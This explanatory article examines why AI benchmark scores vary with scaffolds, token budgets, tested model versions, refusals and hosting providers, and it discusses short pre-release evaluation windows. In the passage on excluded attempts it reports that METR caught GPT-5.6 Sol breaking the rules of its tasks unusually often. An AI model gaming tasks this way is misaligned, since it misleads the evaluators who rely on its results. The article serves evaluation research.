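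Suppose, as an invented example, that V_M = 1, V_IM = 1, V_MA = 0.5 and V_e = 3.29. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, reliability is 1/(1 + 0.02 + 0.25 + 0.033), or 0.77.

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Reliability of the model ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.86 |

Doubling the number of tasks hardly helps, because the largest source of error is the 0.25 from differences between scaffolds, which more tasks don't reduce. Doubling the number of scaffolds instead requires the same number of attempts and raises reliability to 0.86.

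The formula leaves out how much better one scaffold is than another on average, because that difference affects all the models equally and cancels out when they run in the same scaffolds. A scaffold can therefore change scores a great deal without changing the ranking.

For someone choosing a complete product, the test should also measure differences between scaffolds, so the formula for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold counts them as real differences. If the scaffolds' average effects and their effects on particular tasks each have a variance of 1 in the example, ranking combinations with 50 tasks has a reliability of 0.96, compared with only 0.63 for ranking models from one scaffold.

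Hardy and colleagues found the same contrast in real data from nine benchmarks, covering 13 scaffolds and 54 models, with different reasoning settings of one model counted as separate models. Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for the models themselves. Adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the figures for models by no more than about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, the increase would have been only from 0.148 to 0.153.

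They also estimated how closely the model rankings from two scaffolds would match on the same tasks. This agreement is 0.64 in the invented example, and in the real data it ranged from 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 for CORE-Bench.

CORE-Bench has the highest agreement even though changing the scaffold reversed the order of four of the six pairs of Claude models in the earlier table. This is probably because Hardy and colleagues' CORE-Bench data cover 34 models with a wide range of scores. Two scaffolds can both separate the strong models from the weak ones but rank a few models with similar scores differently. An old ranking from a single scaffold is therefore more trustworthy when the models' scores were far apart.

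The estimates for individual benchmarks are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. For example, the interval for Online-Mind2Web's agreement runs from 0.004 to 0.577. The comparisons were also usually between a general scaffold and one designed for the particular test, which may produce larger differences than switching between two general ones. This could explain why Hardy and colleagues found that scaffolds substantially affected which tasks models solved, while Liu and Han found that switching between coding scaffolds changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the test.

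Using several kinds of test makes a general ranking more reliable. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. They also used the nine benchmarks to estimate each model's strength, adjusting for tasks and scaffolds. Ranking models by these estimates matched results on four other benchmarks better than ranking them by simple average scores (mean rank correlation of 0.79 versus 0.46). Three of the four comparisons included only six or seven models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

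## How much does the computing budget change a result?

Evaluators must decide when to stop an attempt as well as which scaffold to use. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to work on a task, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Evaluators usually limit it with a token budget, a cap on how much text the model may read and write. When the model reaches the cap, the scaffold ends the attempt, and the model gets credit only for what it has finished.

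*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reports that doubling an agent's budget from 115,000 to 230,000 output tokens raised its passes from 1 of 48 attempts at building simulations to 32 of 62. The agent did poorly with the smaller budget because it used up its tokens before writing anything. In a small control test, the instructions still gave the old limit but the software enforced the new one, and the agent passed all four attempts, so the improvement came from the extra tokens rather than from the agent knowing about them.

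Budgets are hard to compare across studies because some count only the tokens a model writes, while others also count the tokens it reads. A model can read many times more than it writes because scaffolds resend the record so far at every step. Many studies give no figure. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, written mostly by researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) checked 61 published sources of test results and found no token limit reported in 42 of them.

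### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator with ten million tokens to use on a task can give them all to one attempt or divide them among ten. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 20%, ten attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 89%. But *p* depends on how many tokens each attempt gets. If the task takes at least five million tokens, ten attempts of one million each will all fail.

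Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that successful attempts at the same task need similar numbers of tokens. The chance of solving a task is therefore close to zero at small budgets, climbs over a fairly narrow range of budgets and then levels off. That range differs between tasks, so the average success rate over a large set of tasks rises smoothly. In AISI's hacking tests, the average was roughly *a* + *b* log₂ *B*, where *B* is the budget and *b* is the percentage points gained each time the budget doubles.

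AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase in tokens is 4.6 doublings, each adding an average of about 5.4 percentage points to the success rate. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens.

A graph of score against budget is called a capability curve. If the curve is still rising when the evaluation stops, the score is a lower bound, since some failed attempts would have succeeded with more tokens.

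### What the AI Security Institute found

In its first budget study, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at its private hacking tasks. For about 8% of the tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released in November 2025 made better use of the extra tokens than older ones. Evaluators had usually assumed that extra tokens made little difference, because earlier models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely.

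The average attempt cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. That is still more than many evaluators spend. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a leaderboard that cost $40,000 for 21,730 attempts, or less than $2 each.

McFadyen and colleagues then tested other kinds of work. They gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at each task. The scaffold summarised old material when the record grew long, and models could submit any number of answers. In half the attempts, the models received feedback on whether each answer was correct.

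| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Raised to | Points added | Solved by one long attempt | Solved by ten sharing the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 63% | 65% |
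| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 42% | 61% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50% | 78% |

The points added are averages over the six models, measured from the top of the usual range. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports that going from one to ten million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The gains in the table are smaller because they are measured from a higher starting budget, and most of the improvement falls within the range that published tests already use. A software score from the bottom of that range may be much too low, while one from the top may be close to what the same scaffold would achieve with a larger budget.

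The gains of about 12 points on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models. The FrontierMath figure is also rough because the test had only 12 tasks, each worth more than eight points.

Dividing the budget among ten attempts helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, where a single attempt needs relatively few tokens. On the other three benchmarks, ten attempts scored higher than one only near the largest budgets tested. For three of the newer models, dividing the budget lowered the FrontierMath score.

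### Why long tasks and new models lose most

AISI also compared how long tasks take people with how many tokens AI agents need to complete them. For each of 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, it used the successful attempt by any model that used the fewest tokens. The number of tokens rose roughly as *T*^*e*, where *T* is the human time and the fitted exponent *e* is between 0.7 and 1.0. With an exponent of 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens.

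AISI's round figures don't fit that exponent. They are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. With an exponent of 1, the hour-long task would need 60 times as many tokens as the one-minute task, but in the round figures it needs about a thousand times as many. AISI describes the fit as forthcoming work, and without its details neither the exponent nor the round figures are a safe basis for setting a budget. A more concrete example is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

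The time a person needs for an individual task is a poor guide to how many tokens an agent will use on it. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found only a modest correlation of 0.32 between experts' difficulty ratings for coding tasks and the tokens agents used. About 11% of the tasks rated at over an hour took fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. This is compatible with AISI's broader trend, which covers a wider range of task lengths and counts the fewest tokens needed rather than the number a typical attempt used.

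If longer tasks generally need more tokens, a fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first and shortens the measured time horizon. On AISI's hacking tasks, frontier models' time horizon at an 80% success rate was roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

A cap can also make progress look slower. Suppose an old model can do one-hour tasks and a new one can do eight-hour tasks, but the cap stops every attempt at a task longer than two hours. The horizon then appears to double when it has grown eightfold. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens than with one of 2.5 million. AISI had previously used the lower cap to estimate that horizons on these tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that trend were 60% steeper, horizons would double every 2.9 months, but this is a rough figure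 because the two estimates cover different periods.

Newer models benefit more than older ones from extra tokens, but only on some kinds of task. McFadyen and colleagues measured how fast each model's score rose with the budget once the model had started solving tasks. The rise was steeper for newer models on AISI's hacking tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but there was little or no such pattern on the other three benchmarks. On four of the six benchmarks, newer models also needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve, so a fixed cap is less restrictive on those tasks.

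### Where more tokens add little

On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. The HealthBench models had no tools for checking their advice, but in half the attempts they received a score for each answer. The larger budget still added only about 0.5 points in those attempts, so a lack of feedback can't fully explain the plateau. McFadyen and colleagues say the automated grader or the simple scaffold may have hidden some improvement.

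Tools don't guarantee a gain either. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared agents on Cybench, a hacking test, and BOTS v1, a defensive security test. Success on Cybench rose with spending, but more spending and tool use brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1. AISI's hacking results may therefore not hold even for other cybersecurity work.

Where extra tokens do help, the benefit eventually shrinks. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) ran four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and rated their solutions on the Elo scale used in chess. All four kept improving, but at the largest budgets a tenfold increase added fewer than 400 Elo points. Producing ten times as many independent solutions and keeping the best adds 400, because the best of the larger batch beats the best of the smaller one with odds of ten to one. Further tokens would therefore have been better used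 on fresh attempts, if something could pick out the best solution.

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models and found that performance levelled off as attempts got longer, and that the models' ability to recognise the right answer limited the benefit of making many attempts. The study left out methods that summarise earlier material, which AISI used, so the plateau might come later with them.

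A larger budget does not reliably make up for a weaker model. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a circuit layout design test, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million.

### Choosing a large enough budget

AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when more tokens stop helping a model solve harder tasks. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) uses a similar idea for mathematics questions. It defines the minimum sufficient budget as the smallest one at which a model reaches 95% of its uncapped accuracy and doesn't fall below that level at any higher budget. On two sets of routine problems, 256 tokens were enough. On the competition problems of AIME, no budget met the definition, because some attempts never reached a conclusion. Applying this definition also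 requires at least one test without a cap, which uses a lot of computing.

McFadyen and colleagues compared each model's score at the cap with its score at half the cap. They treated the curve as nearly flat if it rose by less than one point per tenfold increase in budget, or about 0.3 points over the last doubling. Such a small difference is hard to measure. FrontierMath's 12 tasks gave 120 attempts per model, so a single success in the last doubling was enough for the curve to count as still rising.

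A curve can also flatten because of a stopping rule. The scaffold ended an attempt when a model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row, and most unsuccessful attempts ended this way instead of running out of tokens. A different prompt or scaffold might have produced better results with the same budget.

Evaluators can draw much of the curve without running a separate test at every budget. *Beyond Success Rate* took completed attempts and calculated which would still have succeeded under a lower cap. This assumes that the model would have worked the same way if it had known about the lower cap. The control test in the power electronics study supports that assumption, but it included only four attempts.

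Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart from 20 attempts stopped at one million tokens. The full evaluation used five attempts at each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens each. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a model would solve at higher budgets, and those tasks may matter most to someone assessing whether the model is dangerous.

Irregular recommends looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high at small budgets, where almost every attempt fails. As the budget grows, it falls, then eventually rises again as tokens go to attempts that will not succeed. In the power electronics study, doubling the budget cut the energy used per solved task by a factor of eight to fourteen. The budget with the lowest cost per success may still be too small to show everything the model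 can do, because some successes come late and cost more than average.

### When a large budget overstates ability

A score obtained with 50 million tokens can overstate what an ordinary chatbot can do. The way evaluators count successes can also inflate a score. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of a model's submitted answers was correct, even when the model had no way of knowing which one was right. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

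Feedback can inflate a score too. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit more answers added 25.2 points when they were told whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when they weren't. Someone asking an expert question usually can't provide that feedback, but a hacker often can, because it is clear whether an attack has worked.

In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimated how well someone could do by always choosing the best of 21 models for each question in 16 benchmarks. A normal benchmark result, from one run of one model, understates this because models fail on different questions. But choosing the best model after seeing the results overstates it, because some models will have done well by luck. They tried to correct for both errors by running each model ten times on every question.

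The overstatement can be large. Suppose all 21 models have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, so choosing between them brings no benefit. After ten runs each, the highest-scoring model will, on average, have answered correctly in about 79% of its runs.

Fowler and colleagues used two methods to remove this error:

1. They calculated the apparent result for different numbers of runs and extended the curve to an unlimited number, where luck averages out. In its simplest form the curve is α + β*G*^(−λ), where *G* is the number of runs and α is the corrected result. This form needs about 50 runs to be accurate, so with only ten they had to use a more flexible curve.
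2. They built a statistical model in which each question has a topic and a difficulty, and each AI model has an aptitude for each topic. They then chose the best AI model using the estimated chances of success, not the observed results.

The uncorrected results were too high by 1.2% on average. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, the correction lowered the score from 53.6% to 49.1%. Even after correction, ideal choices of model would lead to 54% fewer errors on average than using the best single model. However, *LLMRouterBench* (2026) found that several systems that choose a model automatically, including the commercial service OpenRouter, did no better than always using the best single model.

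According to the paper's subtitle, benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. That figure is the average reduction in errors when a perfect judge, which costs nothing, picks from ten answers by each of the 21 models. The abstract describes the comparison as matched in cost, but the average cost per question rises from $0.17 to $9.34. Guessing also raises scores under this method. GPQA Diamond, on which the combined score reaches 100%, is a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so ten random guesses would include at least one correct answer 94% of the time.

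Tests with large computing budgets may show what will soon be affordable. Lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026) raise the possibility that abilities costing $1 million today could cost $100 next year, a 10,000-fold fall. The researcher Noam Brown argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that companies' safety frameworks should already account for realistic use with large budgets.

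Whether a budget is realistic also depends on the value of the work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising costs: models are doing larger tasks, and they may cost more relative to what a person would charge for the same task. An average of $10 per attempt at a hacking task is little compared with several hours of a specialist's pay, even if it is far more than most people would spend on a chatbot question. A capability curve shows the score at either budget.

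## Is the version that was tested the version people use?

Two tests with the same scaffold and budget can still give different results because they used different versions of a model. Developers may give outside evaluators an early checkpoint. Near the end of training, they pick a launch candidate, the checkpoint they expect to release. They may also make a variant that doesn't refuse requests. After the release, they keep updating the product, and if they publish the trained network, other companies run copies of it.

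| Version | Question it suits | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | Is a worrying ability appearing before training ends? | Further training can change the score |
| Variant without refusals or filters | What could someone do who got past the safeguards? | Ordinary users don't have it |
| Launch candidate | What is the product likely to do at release? | Its refusals can hide abilities, and the company may still change it |
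| Released product | What do users get on a given date? | The company may update it without changing the name |
| Copy run by another company | What do that company's customers get? | The host may have altered the model or its settings |

Testing a single version can't answer all of these questions, so SecureBio, the nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, asks developers for one version as close as possible to the planned product and another without filters or safety training. It states in its reports which of them it had.

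### How refusals limited the test of GPT-5.5

An AI system may decline a request because a filter, which is software separate from the model, blocks the exchange, or because the model was trained to refuse. Turning off the filter leaves the trained refusals in place.

From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biology filters off. It ran its benchmarks on the later checkpoint, which hardly ever refused the knowledge questions.

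| Knowledge test | Score | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0% | none |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% | none |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| World-Class Bio | 53.2% | 4.9% |

The checkpoint outscored every human expert on these tests, except one who had answered only two questions. Refusals were a bigger problem when the model had to use software tools. On one of the three tasks in a benchmark called ABC-Bench, it partly or completely refused 23% of the time. It also refused often on most of the nine tasks in ABLE, which follows a protein-design project from planning to checking the results, and every attempt at one of those tasks contained a refusal. SecureBio ran each task at least 20 times, but too few attempts were free of refusals for it to draw firm conclusions.

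To compare models that refuse at different rates, SecureBio uses refusal-corrected scoring, which leaves out refused attempts and averages the rest. If a model refuses a fraction *r* of the questions and gets a fraction *s* of the others right, its refusal-corrected score is *s*. Counting refusals as failures gives (1 − *r*)*s*, and counting them as successes gives (1 − *r*)*s* + *r*. If the model had answered everything, its score would have been between these two scores.

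On World-Class Bio, GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions and scored 57.2% on the rest. If it had answered every question, its score could have been anywhere from 48% to 64%. It appears to beat the GPT-5.5 checkpoint, which scored 53.2%, but answering the refused questions could have reversed the order. Claude Opus 4 also scored higher than the checkpoint on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, counting only the questions it answered, but it refused over 90% of them. Its possible range is therefore more than 90 points wide, so the comparison is very weak evidence of which model is more capable.

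The corrected score is right only if the refused questions were about as hard for the model as the ones it answered. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) shows how wrong that assumption can be, although its missing answers were due to failures and timeouts rather than refusals. At its highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles, and 82% of those answers were correct, a score ARC Prize kept off its leaderboard. The answers to the easier puzzles had come back first. At the medium setting, o3 returned 93 answers and scored 53% with the missing ones counted as wrong.

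The GPT-5.5 checkpoint sometimes refused a task, offered a safer alternative, and then produced work that met many of the original task's requirements. On several ABLE tasks, its average score across all attempts was higher than the share of attempts without a refusal, so some refusals must have earned credit. Excluding refusals discards evidence of what the model can do and evidence that its refusals don't always withhold help.

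OpenAI reports an upper bound for one of its biology tests by counting every refusal as a success. This raised GPT-5.4's score from 65% to 83.8%, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI's threshold for that test, based on experts' answers, is 80%, so the model exceeded it only when refusals counted as successes. The higher figure is a reasonable basis for precautions but a poor estimate of what the model knows.

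Evaluators face the same choice whenever they leave out attempts. In June, METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol breaking the rules of its tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a wide interval of 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

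### What a version without refusals added

OpenAI gave SecureBio a checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI described as representative of the launch, and a "railfree" variant of it. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a railfree model has no filters and no trained refusals. The filters were also off for the representative checkpoint, so the two differed mainly in refusal training.

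ReproBAIT asks an agent to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper describing it. The launch candidate recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average, and the railfree variant recovered 85%, according to OpenAI's card. Both were willing to do this task, and the difference was small. On a more sensitive agent task, the launch candidate refused outright, while the railfree variant set a new high score and succeeded in the large majority of attempts. SecureBio notes that the variant's method was already known and would be inconvenient in practice.

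A test of the launch candidate alone would have recorded a failure on that task. That result would have accurately described how the model responds to a direct request, but badly underestimated what someone could do with the model after getting around its refusals.

A score from the railfree variant can't show how hard it is to get around Sol's safeguards. After OpenAI released Sol to a limited group of organisations, SecureBio tested the safeguards with a set of benign and high-risk prompts. Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the benign ones. The best models on this test refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. Sol's outright refusal of one agent task was therefore a poor guide to how it would handle dangerous requests in general.

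The launch candidate scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested on three of the four knowledge tests. On World-Class Bio it reached 68%, which SecureBio describes as about nine points above GPT-5.5. But the April checkpoint of GPT-5.5 had scored 53.2%, about 15 points lower than the launch candidate. OpenAI's card lists GPT-5.5 at 59.7%, so a later test of that model must have produced a higher score.

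Refusals can't account for the whole 6.5-point difference between the two GPT-5.5 scores. Even if SecureBio had counted the 4.9% of refused questions as failures in April, leaving them out would have raised the score to only about 56%. OpenAI may have improved the model between the checkpoint and the product, or the later test may have used a different setup. The scaffold made little difference for Sol, which scored about 68% both with and without Codex. Whatever the cause, anyone who used the April figure as GPT-5.5's score would have underestimated that model and overestimated the progress made by the next model.

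### Llama 4 Maverick and o3

On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reported that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, a leaderboard based on votes and also known as Chatbot Arena, which was enough for second place. The downloadable version was different, and a post from 11 April, reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, put it in 32nd place.

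In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer. The Decoder reports that this version fell from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted for features such as length and formatting, so presentation accounted for some of its appeal. The original score showed what Meta could achieve by tuning a model for this kind of vote, but a developer who downloaded Maverick because of that score got a different version.

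Private testing can inflate a score even without such tuning. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta tested 27 private models on the leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4. LMArena let selected companies test versions privately and publish only the best result. As in Fowler and colleagues' comparison of 21 models, the highest score is partly luck. If all 27 versions were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 10 points, the highest would be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues recommend that LMArena publish the score of every version a company submits.

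When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, The Decoder reported that the model had scored 25.2% on the mathematics test FrontierMath. After OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the public version and found a score of about 10%, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025). The December announcement had also included a lower result of no more than 10%, but most people remembered the higher one.

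Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that such differences may arise because OpenAI used a more powerful scaffold, more test-time compute or a different set of problems. BusinessGhana reports that the earlier set had 180 problems and the later one 290. If the later set contained the earlier one, the extra problems can't fully explain the difference. A model that solved 25.2% of the 180 problems solved about 45, so it would have scored nearly 16% on the later set even if it failed all 110 new ones.

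The results on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier test in the ARC series, are easier to interpret because ARC Prize tested both versions of o3 on its semi-private puzzles.

| Version of o3 | ARC-AGI-1 | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 preview | 76% (low compute), 88% (high compute) | 25.2% |
| April 2025 release | 41% (low reasoning), 53% (medium reasoning) | about 10% |

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that users couldn't get as much test-time compute as the preview had used. The preview had also been trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, while OpenAI said it hadn't trained the released model directly on the test. The drop of about 35 points therefore combines differences in the model, its test-time compute and its training on ARC-AGI-1 data. The December scores showed what OpenAI's technology could do at great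 expense, but they were a poor predictor of how the product released four months later would perform.

Neither FrontierMath score can be compared with a recent one, because the test has also changed. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

### Changes under the same name

Llama 4 and o3 changed before the public could use them, but a product can also change after release. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve. The older GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task over those three months.

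Chen and colleagues attribute part of GPT-4's drop in mathematical accuracy to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. A different prompt might have recovered some of the lost accuracy, so the results don't show that GPT-4 had lost a mathematical ability. But anyone who kept using the March prompt would have had worse results from a service with the same name.

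A name can also refer to two models at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published on 6 August, introduced an updated GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT, while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the earlier version. OpenAI calls them the August and July versions, but a study that reports only "GPT-5.6 Sol" could mean either.

On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical work for clinicians, OpenAI lists 60.5 for the earlier Sol and 54.0 for the August version. The August version may be weaker on this test, or OpenAI may have run the two at different reasoning settings. In either case, 54.0 is a poor guide to Sol in Codex, as 60.5 is to Sol in ChatGPT.

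Developers' own comparisons can also mix model versions from different dates. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says its figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those it published earlier. The recent figures help someone choosing between products on sale, but a reader tracing progress over time needs each model's score at launch.

### Copies on other companies' computers

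A trained model stays fixed once its developer publishes it, which should make results easier to reproduce. But many people can't run a large model themselves, so they pay a hosting company for access. To save money, the host may quantize the model, which means storing its numbers less precisely. The host may also cap answers at a shorter length or have bugs in its software.

Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosts on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and averaged four runs for each. Every model's score varied by host. Some hosts returned empty or shortened answers, and some cut answers off below the length limit they advertised. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was run on Amazon Bedrock through the reseller OpenRouter, requests lost the reasoning setting, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels.

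If the host still returned an error after several tries, Epoch AI counted the question as failed, which it wouldn't normally do when reporting a model's score. Some of the variation therefore reflects unreliable service rather than a worse copy of the model. Users get no answer when these errors occur, but an estimate of what the model can do should exclude them.

*Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a similar comparison by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which ran gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics competition 32 times on each host and also found surprising differences between them.

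Hosting bugs seem to affect newer models more. Epoch AI found that hosts served GLM-4.6, then a recent release, noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. These bugs tend to disappear over time, but evaluators want to test a model as soon as it comes out, when bugs are most likely to lower its scores.

### Can a statistical test tell two versions apart?

Comparing benchmark scores is a crude way to check whether two services run the same model, because different models can have the same score. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text itself. Their method tests whether two services produce the same range of answers with the same probabilities:

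1. The auditor chooses a set of prompts. In the main experiments these were 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages, which the model had to continue.
2. The auditor collects about ten answers per prompt from a trusted copy of the model and ten from the service under test, with the same settings. Each answer is up to 50 tokens long.
3. A program compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token or character.
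4. The program calculates *D* = *S*_RR + *S*_TT − 2*S*_RT. Here *S*_RR is the average similarity between two answers from the reference copy, *S*_TT is the average between two from the tested service, and *S*_RT is the average between one of each.
5. To find out whether *D* could be due to chance, the program shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates it. If the real value is larger than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the services differ.

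Suppose two reference answers match at 30% of positions on average, two answers from the service match at 40%, and a reference answer matches an answer from the service at 25%. Then *D* is 0.30 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.25, or 0.20. If all three averages were 30%, *D* would be zero.

In simulations, the test detected quantized or watermarked models a median of 77.4% of the time. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a company recognise text its model wrote.) The test could also usually detect a small amount of extra training, even when that training was unrelated to the prompts. It was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, a common and fairly mild form of compression.

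Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. They accepted a service if it matched Meta's model at either full or 16-bit precision, and used a stricter threshold than in step 5. Eleven services still differed, though fewer than one false alarm would be expected. Perplexity's copy of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

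Two services can produce different text without differing in ability. On a set of programming problems, the measured distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy scores. A failed test is therefore a reason to rerun the evaluation on the service people use, but it doesn't show how much the score will change or in which direction.

The method also needs a trusted reference. If a model's developer keeps the network private, an auditor can use the developer's own service, or compare saved answers with later ones to detect unannounced updates. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used official services as the reference for checking "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models. It applied both the equality test and a tool that identifies models from their answers to selected prompts. Both methods indicated that one reseller's versions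 of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from OpenAI's.

*Real Money, Fake Models* warns that passing the equality test doesn't certify a service, because the result covers only the prompts in the sample. A comparison of the first 50 tokens also can't detect a host that cuts off answers after 32,000 tokens. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b needs more than that on GPQA Diamond, so such a host could run the right model and still return a much lower score.

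## What is lost when an evaluation is short or poorly resourced?

Evaluators need time to get the version, scaffold and budget right, and outside evaluators often have only a few days with a model before its release. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra, according to NPR. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ended up with only four days. When evaluators drop a test, readers get no score for it, whereas they might have questioned a low one.

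SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio also commits to explaining in its reports how a lack of time or access probably affected its judgement of the risk.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which AI companies sign voluntarily, also mentions 20 business days, but only as an example of an appropriate period. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a requirement for most evaluations. Under the code, companies must allow enough time to design or adapt the tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. They can go without outside evaluators if the new model is no riskier than one they have already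 assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified.

| Model | Outside evaluator | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | several | one week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI and Apollo Research | less than a week |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | eight calendar days |
| Astra | SecureBio | four business days (six calendar days) |

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to complete evaluations that had once taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing.

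### What goes wrong at each stage

| Stage | What happens if evaluators rush it | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | The model gets the wrong tools, permissions or starting point | Too high or too low |
| Debugging | Broken tools and lost connections count as the model's failures | Usually too low |
| Elicitation | The model works with prompts or a scaffold that don't suit it | Too low |
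| Runs | Few tasks and few attempts leave more to chance | Too high or too low |
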